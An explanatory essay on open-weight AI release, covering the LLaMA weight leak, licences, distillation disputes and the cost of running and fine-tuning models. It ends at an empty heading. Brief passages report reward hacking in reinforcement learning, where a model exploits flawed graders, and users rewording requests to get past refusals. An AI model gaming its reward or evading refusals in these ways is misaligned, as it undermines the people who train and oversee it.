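# Open release of AI models: whether companies have lost control of them, and who can now build dangerous systems

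## What is released when an AI model is "open"

Large language models are computer systems that learn from very large collections of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models on their own servers, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Outsiders use them through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. A model available only in this way is called closed. Meta, on and off, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have instead published files that anyone can download and run. People call these models "open", often "open source", but what the releases contain varies a great deal.

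The argument over who controls AI has centered on open release since early 2023, when files from Meta's language model LLaMA leaked. Some observers concluded that companies had lost control of AI and that hobbyists would build on it from then on. "Control" here means a company's control over copies of its model, not people's ability to control an AI system that acts on its own. Judging the claim requires knowing what the files are and what a person can do with each.

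### The parts of a model

A language model produces text by arithmetic. A program converts the user's words into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It then repeats the calculation for the token after that. The numbers the program multiplies by are the model's weights, which start out random. During training, a second program feeds text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The first and most expensive stage of training, called pre-training, uses trillions of tokens.

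*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists the parts that a developer can publish or withhold separately: the architecture (code that specifies the layers and how they connect), the weights, the inference code that runs the finished model, and the training code that adjusts the weights. The training data is a fifth part. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, gives a sense of the sizes involved. The developer's page for the model family, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion weights for each version and 28.5 trillion tokens of pre-training data for the original GLM-5. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

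The running code is the least valuable of these parts. Seger and colleagues point out that outside developers can easily write their own or have a chatbot write it, and that it need not match the original. Without weights, the program has only random numbers to multiply by, and its output is gibberish. Meta published LLaMA's code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved. Anyone else who wanted the model would have had to train it, and in 2023 only large technology companies, governments and well-funded start-ups had the computing power to do that for a model near the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Their training would have produced different weights, which might have worked just as well. LLaMA's weights then leaked, so others could run the model without training it themselves.

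Most writing on the risks of release concentrates on weights because they hold the result of training, the costly stage. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) notes that copying or running a published model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Weights also let a person fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to change its behaviour or skills.

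### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Open source is a stricter standard, and its meaning in software has been settled since the late 1990s. Anyone may view, use, modify and redistribute the source code for any purpose, and the code must come in the form a programmer would choose for making changes. Nobody had a clear answer to what that form would be for an AI model.

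In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply to anything offered as "open source weights", so releasing the weights alone does not qualify, however permissive the licence.

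The definition does not require developers to release all their training data, and this split the open-source community. At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla and SUSE, had endorsed it by December 2024, but criticism was also growing, as Cassel reported in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that training data is a neural network's source code because it programs the network. Schneier proposed calling models released without it "open weights" and keeping the meaning of "open source" unchanged. Bradley Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected that the public still could not reproduce the process that built a model. Kühn blamed the drafters for deciding in advance that a definition no existing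 system could meet would be pointless, and wanted them to reissue the text as recommendations.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* replies to critics mainly with legal arguments. It sorts training data into four classes: data that anyone may reshare, public data that others can inspect while it stays online, data that others can obtain (perhaps for a fee), and data that nobody may pass on, such as patient records. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid republishing it. All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, gives the example of the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, which allow training but not redistribution. Requiring developers to release every training document would therefore limit open-source AI to what they could build with fully open data, and would rule out most medical models.

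Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's director, replied in the comments on Schneier's post that a developer must release all the data it can legally share. The definition itself is looser, asking for descriptions and listings, while the duty to share appears in the accompanying answers. A year later, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unpersuaded. At Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, a proposal to class models without their training data as failing its free-software guidelines was withdrawn, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025).

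The dispute matters less for misuse, because a person who wants to run a model or change its behaviour needs the weights but not the original data. The data matters to people who want to find out why a model behaves as it does, or to rebuild it with some of that data left out.

### Steps between closed and open

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six steps, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. The table lists the steps and adds some later models in the last two rows.

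| Step | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, sometimes not even an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT at its launch |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 at its launch |
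| Downloadable | The weights, with some other parts withheld | Llama 2, GLM-5.2, Nvidia's Nemotron |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J, Ai2's OLMo |

Staged release describes a timetable, while the other terms in this list describe kinds of access. The main difference in control is between API access and download. A company that runs the model itself can watch what users do, limit how many requests they send, and cut them off, but it can do none of this after they download the model. Approving each downloader in advance does not help much. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles. Staged release can also fail through leaks. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

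A fully open model differs from one that can merely be downloaded mostly in how much outsiders can know about it. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), uses Nvidia's Nemotron models as the main example of a middle position, since Nvidia releases much but not all of their training data. OLMo, which Lambert helped to build at the research institute Ai2, comes with weights, data and code. OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia were among the models that passed when volunteers tried out the Open Source Initiative's definition. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing parts, unsuitable licences or both.

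### What licences add

How much a developer publishes is independent of what its licence permits. Meta announced Llama 2 as open source in July 2023, but the licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release to request a separate licence from Meta. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, observed that the threshold seemed to shut out a few notable rivals, including Snapchat and TikTok. The licence also prohibited using Llama 2 to improve other large language models.

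GLM-5.2 is close to the reverse case. Z.ai released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the work, and its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, advertises "no regional limits". But *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai did not disclose the training data or the methods specific to the model. Without those disclosures, GLM-5.2 falls short of open-source AI, even though its licensing is about as open as a model's can be.

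Licence terms have since loosened at some companies and tightened at others. Meta released its Muse Glimmer model in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Several Chinese developers have become stricter, according to the newsletter Interconnects, which discusses Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which Willison (2026) quotes, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot calls the model "open weight" rather than "open source". For GLM-5.3, Z.ai requires a security review from companies above $10 billion, according to Lambert, who adds that courts have not tested many of these conditions.

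Such licence clauses govern competition between firms that have lawyers and something to lose, but they do much less to prevent misuse. Seger and colleagues leave licences out of their risk analysis because breaches are hard to trace once the files are public, and because a person planning serious harm will not worry about breaching a licence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly prohibited such use.

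### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Supporters of open release often argue by analogy with open-source software, where decades of sharing have lowered costs, weakened monopolies and improved quality, because many people read the code and report faults. The analogy partly holds. People can adapt an open-weight model without asking permission, and many do. Özcan and colleagues report that by July 2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models.

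Open models are harder to inspect and repair than open-source software. The Open Source Initiative contrasts them with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Humans wrote the kernel, developers can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from its source. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, and even its creators have trouble repeating a training run exactly. If a model gives dangerous advice, no reviewer can find the faulty line among 744 billion numbers and correct it. The usual remedy is to train the model further, then test whether that behaviour, or anything else, has changed.

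Once a model has been repaired, the new version still has to reach its users. An online service can replace its model overnight for everyone, but a developer of downloadable weights can only post new files, and the old ones keep working wherever someone has kept them. Seger and colleagues write that release has no "undo" function. Open-source software has this problem too, but people who ignore a security fix usually leave their own computers exposed, so they have a reason to install it. With a model, the flaw may be exactly what a malicious user wants, and the harm falls on someone else.

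### Three things "developing a dangerous system" can mean

The claim that anyone can now develop dangerous AI runs together three activities with very different requirements.

Training a dangerous model from scratch takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing power. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million and expected it to rise to billions. Matching an older model quickly gets cheaper, however. By their figures, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and by September 2022 it was theoretically possible to train an equally capable model for $450,000. Publishing weights does not give anyone the computing power to train a new model. Publishing training and data-cleaning code does reduce the labour, so a fully open release helps more than weights alone.

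A person can also turn an existing model into a dangerous one. Someone else has already paid for pre-training, so the remaining work is fine-tuning the model or changing the surrounding software. Seger and colleagues judged that a graduate-level course in machine learning teaches enough to fine-tune a model. They thought adding a dangerous skill was harder than removing a filter, because it requires suitable training examples. A company that sells fine-tuning through an API can inspect those examples, but nobody inspects them when the fine-tuning happens on a private machine. The starting model need not be large or general. Seger and colleagues cite work by Urbina and colleagues showing that ordinary drug-discovery tools could help to design chemical weapons.

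People can use an existing model to do harm without developing anything. Someone asks for help with a fraud or a break-in, and the model complies, or the person finds a wording that gets past its refusal. This also happens with closed models, and Solaiman noted that systems remain vulnerable to attack even when outsiders can only send queries. When someone runs a model from downloaded weights, however, the company has no account to suspend or records to search.

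The LLaMA leak let hobbyists use and alter the model, but did not give them the means to train its successor. Evidence about one of these activities is therefore of little use in judging the others. For example, a criminal's use of a downloaded model to write fraudulent emails is no reason to think the criminal could build a more capable model.

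## How companies lose control of a model

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the model, but only the code was open to everyone. Researchers had to apply for access to the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

Meta wanted people without large computers to be able to study language models. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that Meta's model with 13 billion weights outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size, and that it ran on a single graphics chip. These advantages also made the files attractive to people Meta had not given access.

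### How the weights spread

On 3 March the weights appeared as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent also send pieces of it to each other, so shutting down one server doesn't stop the sharing. shawwn (2023), an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but that one of the files that had already arrived contained a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. The link delivered the weights straight from Meta's servers, and shawwn told everyone about it.

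Meta disabled the link within two hours. About 90 minutes later, shawwn had copied the weights to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads and changed a download script to fetch them from there. The post announcing this drew more than 140,000 views, and shawwn assumed that thousands of people got the model that way.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. It is unclear how strict the process was, but The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites Reddit users who said Meta gave access without much questioning.

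The company then turned to copyright law. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that users had put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face and that Meta filed takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to act against shawwn's repository, and GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories, most of them other users' copies. Meta could probably have found the leaker too, though that would not have retrieved any files. As shawwn pointed out, Meta seems to have issued a separate link to each approved applicant, and could have looked for the one in the torrent.

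In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that it should have known LLaMA would spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked what safeguards Meta had in place to prevent this, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or in a restricted environment on its own systems.

Meta published LLaMA's source code on purpose, but the weights leaked. People sometimes mistakenly describe the episode as a leak of source code, and press reports added to the confusion. A New York Times article that the NZ Herald carried said Meta had released LLaMA's "underlying computer code into the wild", and only later explained that the weights were the significant part.

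### The argument that control is gone

By the end of May, the leak had become the basis for a general argument about who controls AI. Schneier and Waldo (2023), in *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter*, an essay for Slate, contended that the technology had become a playground for anyone with "curiosity, coding skills, and a good laptop". (Jim Waldo is a computer scientist.) The essay is informal, but its argument comes down to four premises:

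1. Companies cannot take back models that people have already copied. If they now retreat from open release, "it's too late".
2. Small models that the community builds on releases such as LLaMA are nearly as good as the largest ones, and they run on home computers.
3. Power therefore moves from large firms to hobbyists, researchers and small companies.
4. Governments can no longer regulate research and development, because too many people in too many countries are doing it. They can regulate only how people use the models, or offer incentives.

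The permanence of copies proves little by itself, because a company could lose control of every copy of one model and keep its lead by training a better one. Power shifts to hobbyists only if their models stay close to the best, and regulation has to be limited to how people use models only if development has moved to hobbyists. So most of the argument depends on how good the small models are.

Schneier and Waldo blur the difference between training a model and altering one. They contrast the tens of thousands of machines needed to train a new model with the few hours it takes to customise an existing one on a laptop, but someone had to train the existing model first. They partly concede this when they write that open source "isn't very good at original innovations" and that most of the new community models were built on LLaMA. They also make training sound easier than it was by putting the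 data behind the big companies' models at tens of billions of bytes. The datasets that Touvron and colleagues list for LLaMA total about 4.7 trillion bytes.

### The Google memo

Schneier and Waldo cited a leaked Google memo that made the same case in commercial terms. Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *'We have no secret sauce'*, identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, who posted it on an internal system in early April. Employees shared it thousands of times. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on the site SemiAnalysis on 4 May, as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors.

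Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and a 13-billion-weight model that Google struggled to do with $10 million and a 540-billion-weight model. Much of this came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that stores the changes to a model as a small separate file. People could add improvements on top of earlier ones, while a company that retrained a giant model from scratch lost such improvements. Sernau expected customers to stop paying for restricted models once free ones were comparable, and advised Google to publish the weights of some small models.

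The memo is more measured than Schneier and Waldo's summary. They reported that, according to the memo, the open-source community had "an overwhelming lead". Sernau wrote that outsiders were "lapping us", but also that Google's models still had a slight edge in quality. He called Meta the "one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its architecture for free. If he was right, the leak of Meta's model had strengthened at least one of the large firms that were supposed to be losing power.

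SemiAnalysis said in its introduction that it disagreed with the memo, and others soon explained why they did too. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group that had contributed to open models, agreed that the companies' technical advantage was eroding but thought their business position and resources would last. Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats* that recent progress in open models came mainly from the release of better base models, which have only been through pre-training. By Lambert's rough rules of thumb, turning a base model into a good chatbot took at least 10,000 written answers and then 100,000 comparisons between answers. Google and OpenAI might each receive 100,000 prompts a day from users. Hobbyists had much less data and were training mostly on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4.

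Others objected that hobbyists lacked computing power. Volker Schwaberow, commenting on *Open-Source LLMs*, a repost of the Slate essay on Schneier on Security, pointed out that only a few companies and institutions could train large models, and that even open projects ran on corporate platforms. shawwn, who was delighted by the leak, had seen how hard training was while helping to start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trains open models. The volunteers took several months just to organise the training data.

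These are good objections to the claim that Google and OpenAI had no advantage. They are weaker against another of Sernau's remarks, that the companies' control over how people use language models "is a fiction" because anyone they refuse can use a free model instead. A free model does not have to be as good as Google's to help someone write scam emails.

### Four ways to lose control

A company can lose control of a model or its capabilities in four ways, and the recipient gets something different in each case. One is a leak, which is how LLaMA's weights got out.

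| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still lacks | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Weights, code to run them, documentation and a licence | Usually the training data | Enforce the licence, withhold later models |
| Leak | Whatever files got out | Permission to use them | Have copies removed from websites, sue |
| Theft | Whatever files the thief copied | Permission, and often technical help | Pursue the thief, perhaps before the files spread |
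| Distillation | Answers to use as training examples | The original weights and code | Close accounts, limit requests |

Companies now publish most of the leading open models on purpose, so "lost" is the wrong word in most cases. Days after the leak, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research, and in July Meta released the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), reports that pre-training took 3.3 million chip-hours, which users did not have to pay for. Meta expected to benefit from the release, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the New York Times, "The platform that will win will be the open one." A company that releases a model to win users and influence chooses to give up control of the copies, even if outsiders think the choice reckless.

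A leak can give away nearly as much. Touvron and colleagues report that the largest LLaMA took about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. At the $2 an hour that shawwn, an experienced hobbyist, quoted for renting one of these chips, that comes to about $2 million, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. But the recipients did not get a finished chatbot, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to follow instructions. Many early users also lacked the know-how to run the model well and thought the model itself was bad. Within days, shawwn traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's sample code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and got much better text by changing them.

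#### When source code does leak

Anthropic had a real leak in March 2026, of the source code for Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on its Claude models. Software companies usually scramble such code before distributing it. *Inside Claude Code*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported that a new version accidentally included a file that could reverse the scrambling, and that the decoded files, more than 512,000 lines of code, were soon on social media. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company blamed human error and said no customer data or credentials were exposed. An early version of the tool had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

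The code was for the "harness", the software that gives a model instructions for using other tools and sets some limits on what it does. Competitors could learn from it, and Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought it might help sophisticated attackers get around safeguards. But the code did not include Claude's weights, so someone with all 512,000 lines would still have to send requests to Anthropic's servers, where the company could refuse them, or connect the harness to a different model. Anthropic therefore kept control of its model despite losing the secrecy of its code. Meta had lost control of the LLaMA model itself, whose code it had given away.

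#### Theft and distillation

An intruder or a dishonest employee could steal the same files that a leaker would post, but a government or criminal group that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself. Hobbyists may therefore gain nothing, and the company may not find out for a long time. The authorities have some chance of seizing the files while only a few copies exist. The thief also needs enough hardware to run the model, which for a frontier system means far more than a laptop.

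Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a closed model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and uses them to fine-tune its own model. This does not require taking any of the closed model's files.

In 2023, training a model on ChatGPT's answers gave developers less than it seemed to. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA this way. They showed pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation, to about 70 crowd workers without saying which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, models trained on a broad mix of conversations did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. They copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised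 style without its accuracy, and the crowd workers often missed the errors. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task, where a model trained on about 6,000 synthetic factual questions and answers came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need vastly more examples or a stronger base model. The developers that Anthropic accused of distillation in 2026 already had strong base models, and it alleges that they collected far more examples. In February it alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. ARY News' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of massive 'distillation' attack on Claude* (2026) attributes 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, which concentrated on coding and tool use.

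In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, against Alibaba. In a letter seen by Reuters (2026), it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The letter went to US senators and White House officials, among others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The campaign would have produced over 300 times as many examples as the broad collection that Gudibande and colleagues used. But each account would have averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company checking accounts one at a time might notice nothing unusual.

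Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the case there in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In the article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common across the industry. He is right that it is common, but the dispute is about who ran the accounts and whether they were fraudulent, and all the figures come from Anthropic. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much Alibaba's models improved, if anyone trained them on the answers. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that US export controls do not currently cover distillation of this kind.

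A company that suspects another developer of distilling its model can close the accounts involved, and it still controls the model's weights. But it cannot take back the answers the developer has already collected. If the developer publishes a model trained on those answers, some of what the closed model could do becomes available to everyone.

### Whether anyone can recall the copies

The LLaMA leak is a fair test of Schneier and Waldo's premise that companies cannot take back their models. Meta noticed quickly, cut off its own link within hours of its becoming widely known, and had a legal procedure that GitHub followed. People kept using the weights anyway. By early April, when Sernau wrote the memo, outsiders had run LLaMA on a laptop and a Raspberry Pi (a very small, cheap computer) and had released a series of modified versions, including Stanford's Alpaca. LoRA made recall even harder,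 because people could share their modifications without including Meta's weights. Anthropic could not recall ordinary code either. It promptly withdrew the Claude Code package, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

Takedowns and licences did restrain some people. Stanford's researchers held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the release with Meta, and companies could not legally build products on LLaMA. *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

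The premise therefore holds for weights that have become public, but Schneier and Waldo's conclusion that it is too late to control the technology as a whole does not follow from it. OpenAI still controlled GPT-4 after Meta lost control of LLaMA, and Meta could have kept its next model on its own servers. A developer can decide whether to release the weights of each new model.

How much an old copy of a model matters depends on what people use it for. LLaMA lost most of its commercial value as better models appeared. But if a company releases a model that can help someone cause serious harm, newer models will not make it safer, and the only protection will be the defences people have built since its release.

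## What people can build from downloaded weights

Someone with a model's weights can run the model, shrink it to fit smaller hardware, train it further, combine it with related models, or use it to train a new one. Most of this is much cheaper than pre-training, but costs range from almost nothing to millions of dollars, so what people can build depends largely on how much they can spend.

### Running a model

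A computer that runs a model needs enough memory to hold its weights. The amount in bytes is the number of weights times the number of bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits per weight, a common format for published models, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 GB.

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values, so quantisation software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group. One group can then cover very small numbers and another larger ones. The rounding reduces accuracy, usually a little at 4 bits and much more at 2. At 4 bits, the model with 30 billion weights shrinks to about 15 GB.

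The table shows the same calculation for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The table's hardware prices are based on H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives a price of roughly $40,000 per chip, and *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) assumes a rent of $2.50 to $3 an hour.

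| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | H100s to hold it | Price to buy | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | $40,000 | $2.50–3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 5 | $200,000 | $12.50–15 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | $720,000 | $45–54 |

The mid-sized model fits on a gaming graphics card, so it doesn't really need an H100. Nvidia's RTX 5090, for example, has 32 GB of memory and launched at $1,999 in January 2025.

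For the two larger models, the table gives the minimum number of chips. Five H100s would leave GLM-5.2 only 28 GB for the text it is processing, and data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight. The chips to fill whole servers would cost $320,000 for GLM-5.2 and $960,000 for Kimi K3, before other equipment or electricity. At these prices, a buyer would have to use a chip around the clock for at least a year and a half to save money over renting. Someone who needs a very large model for a weekend can rent the hardware for a few thousand dollars at most.

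A large model can also run from ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than a graphics chip's memory but slower. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion weights for each token, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so an owner can run it this way. At 4 bits per weight, the computer has to read about 20 GB for each token, so memory that delivers 200 GB a second allows at most ten tokens a second. GLM-5.3 wrote about 75,000 tokens per task on Z.ai's own coding benchmark, which would take at least two hours at that speed, against 14 minutes at the 90 tokens a second that the article lists for the model. Few businesses could serve customers this slowly, but it may be enough for one person who is willing to wait.

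### Changing a model cheaply

Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the program also has to keep track of how to change each weight. A common method needs about 16 bytes for every weight it trains, to store the weight, the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. Fine-tuning all the weights of the 30-billion-weight model would take about 480 GB, the memory of six H100s, even though the model runs on a gaming card.

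Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. A language model's layers consist largely of matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. The adapted model uses the sum:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the user picks a rank of 16. B then has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the program trains 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the 67,108,864 in W. The product BA is the same size as W, so the program can add the two once training ends, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes it.

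Every row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A, so LoRA cannot change each weight in W independently. This usually matters little when teaching a model a tone, a format or a narrow skill. But A and B can have too few parameters to capture a very large set of new examples, and ordinary fine-tuning then does better.

If LoRA trained the same 0.4% share of the whole 30-billion-weight model, it would train about 120 million numbers, which need roughly 2 GB of memory. The original weights can stay at 4 bits because training doesn't change them, so they add 15 GB. The total is 17 GB, plus some working memory for the training examples, so a gaming card that can run the model can also fine-tune it. In the example above, the finished file would hold only B and A, which take up half a megabyte at two bytes per number, compared with 134 megabytes for W.

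People who don't own a suitable GPU can rent one, or use a service such as Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, which lets customers fine-tune Qwen, GLM and Kimi models on the company's hardware. The company running such a service can refuse a customer, but it can't control how a customer uses the fine-tuned model after downloading it.

### What cheap fine-tuning achieved in 2023

Stanford's Alpaca, released in March 2023, showed how little money it could take to fine-tune a downloaded model. The researchers had an OpenAI model expand 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them. Generating the examples cost less than $500, and three hours of training on eight chips cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The Stanford group had trained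 all of LLaMA's weights, but another developer soon got similar results in a few hours on one gaming card using LoRA, which trains far fewer weights.

The $600 model's tie with an OpenAI model was weak evidence of equal ability, because it rested on the preferences of five people reading fairly short answers. The study by Gudibande and colleagues, published later that year, found that imitations copied ChatGPT's style more than its ability. In its broad tests, a larger base model helped, but more imitation data brought little improvement. Hobbyists could cheaply train a model to write like a good chatbot, but its knowledge and skill had to come from pre-training.

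### What GLM-5.3 gained from further training

GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that further training can add a lot of ability to an existing model. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but had far more post-training (all the training that follows pre-training), according to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026).

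吕 reports that, by Z.ai's figures, the model's score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, which tests long software-engineering tasks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured a smaller but still large gain, from 53 to 60 on an index that combines nine evaluations. This put GLM-5.3 level with Kimi K3, which has almost four times as many weights. GLM-5.3 was weaker on general knowledge, answering 34% of the questions correctly on one test of facts, well below other top models. One would expect this if the extra training mostly taught it to carry out tasks.

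Alpaca learned to copy answers, while GLM-5.3 improved through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The attempts take place in simulated workspaces called "environments". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one in which the model received a machine-learning engineer's working setup and had to find out why training was running slowly, speed it up, and prove that the output had not got worse.

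Z.ai needed more training environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Z.ai counted a grader's verdicts only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected untouched or unfinished work. A bad grader is a serious problem because the model learns whatever earns the reward, including ways to get it without doing the task. Even with good graders, GLM-5.3 became much better at exploiting software flaws than Z.ai had intended.

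Z.ai said that it used tens of times as many long-task environments for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2, more varied types of environment, and a very long period of post-training, according to *智谱发布GLM-5.3 后训练Scaling提升智能上界* (可, 2026). It has not said how many chips it used or what the training cost.

Other developers' figures give some idea of how much computing post-training takes. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell, Lambert (2026) showed data on a million task attempts from one day of a training run at Microsoft AI, which Lambert does not count among the frontier developers. The median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Lambert also cited SemiAnalysis estimates that, for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, pre-training's share of computing power fell from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training's share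 rose from 5% to 55%. Lambert concludes that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for most groups, much as pre-training had by early 2023.

A hobbyist can therefore afford to make a narrow change with LoRA, but broad improvement of the kind that produced GLM-5.3 is a large industrial project. GLM-5.2's MIT licence allowed other people to attempt that project, and *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Z.ai and Tsinghua University, had described the training system. Other groups lacked the environments, the graders and the computing time, which a well-funded company could obtain but a hobbyist could not. Hobbyists don't have to repeat the work, however, because Z.ai has since put the improved model on Hugging Face, on a page titled *GLM-5.3*, and anyone can build on it.

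### Merging and distilling

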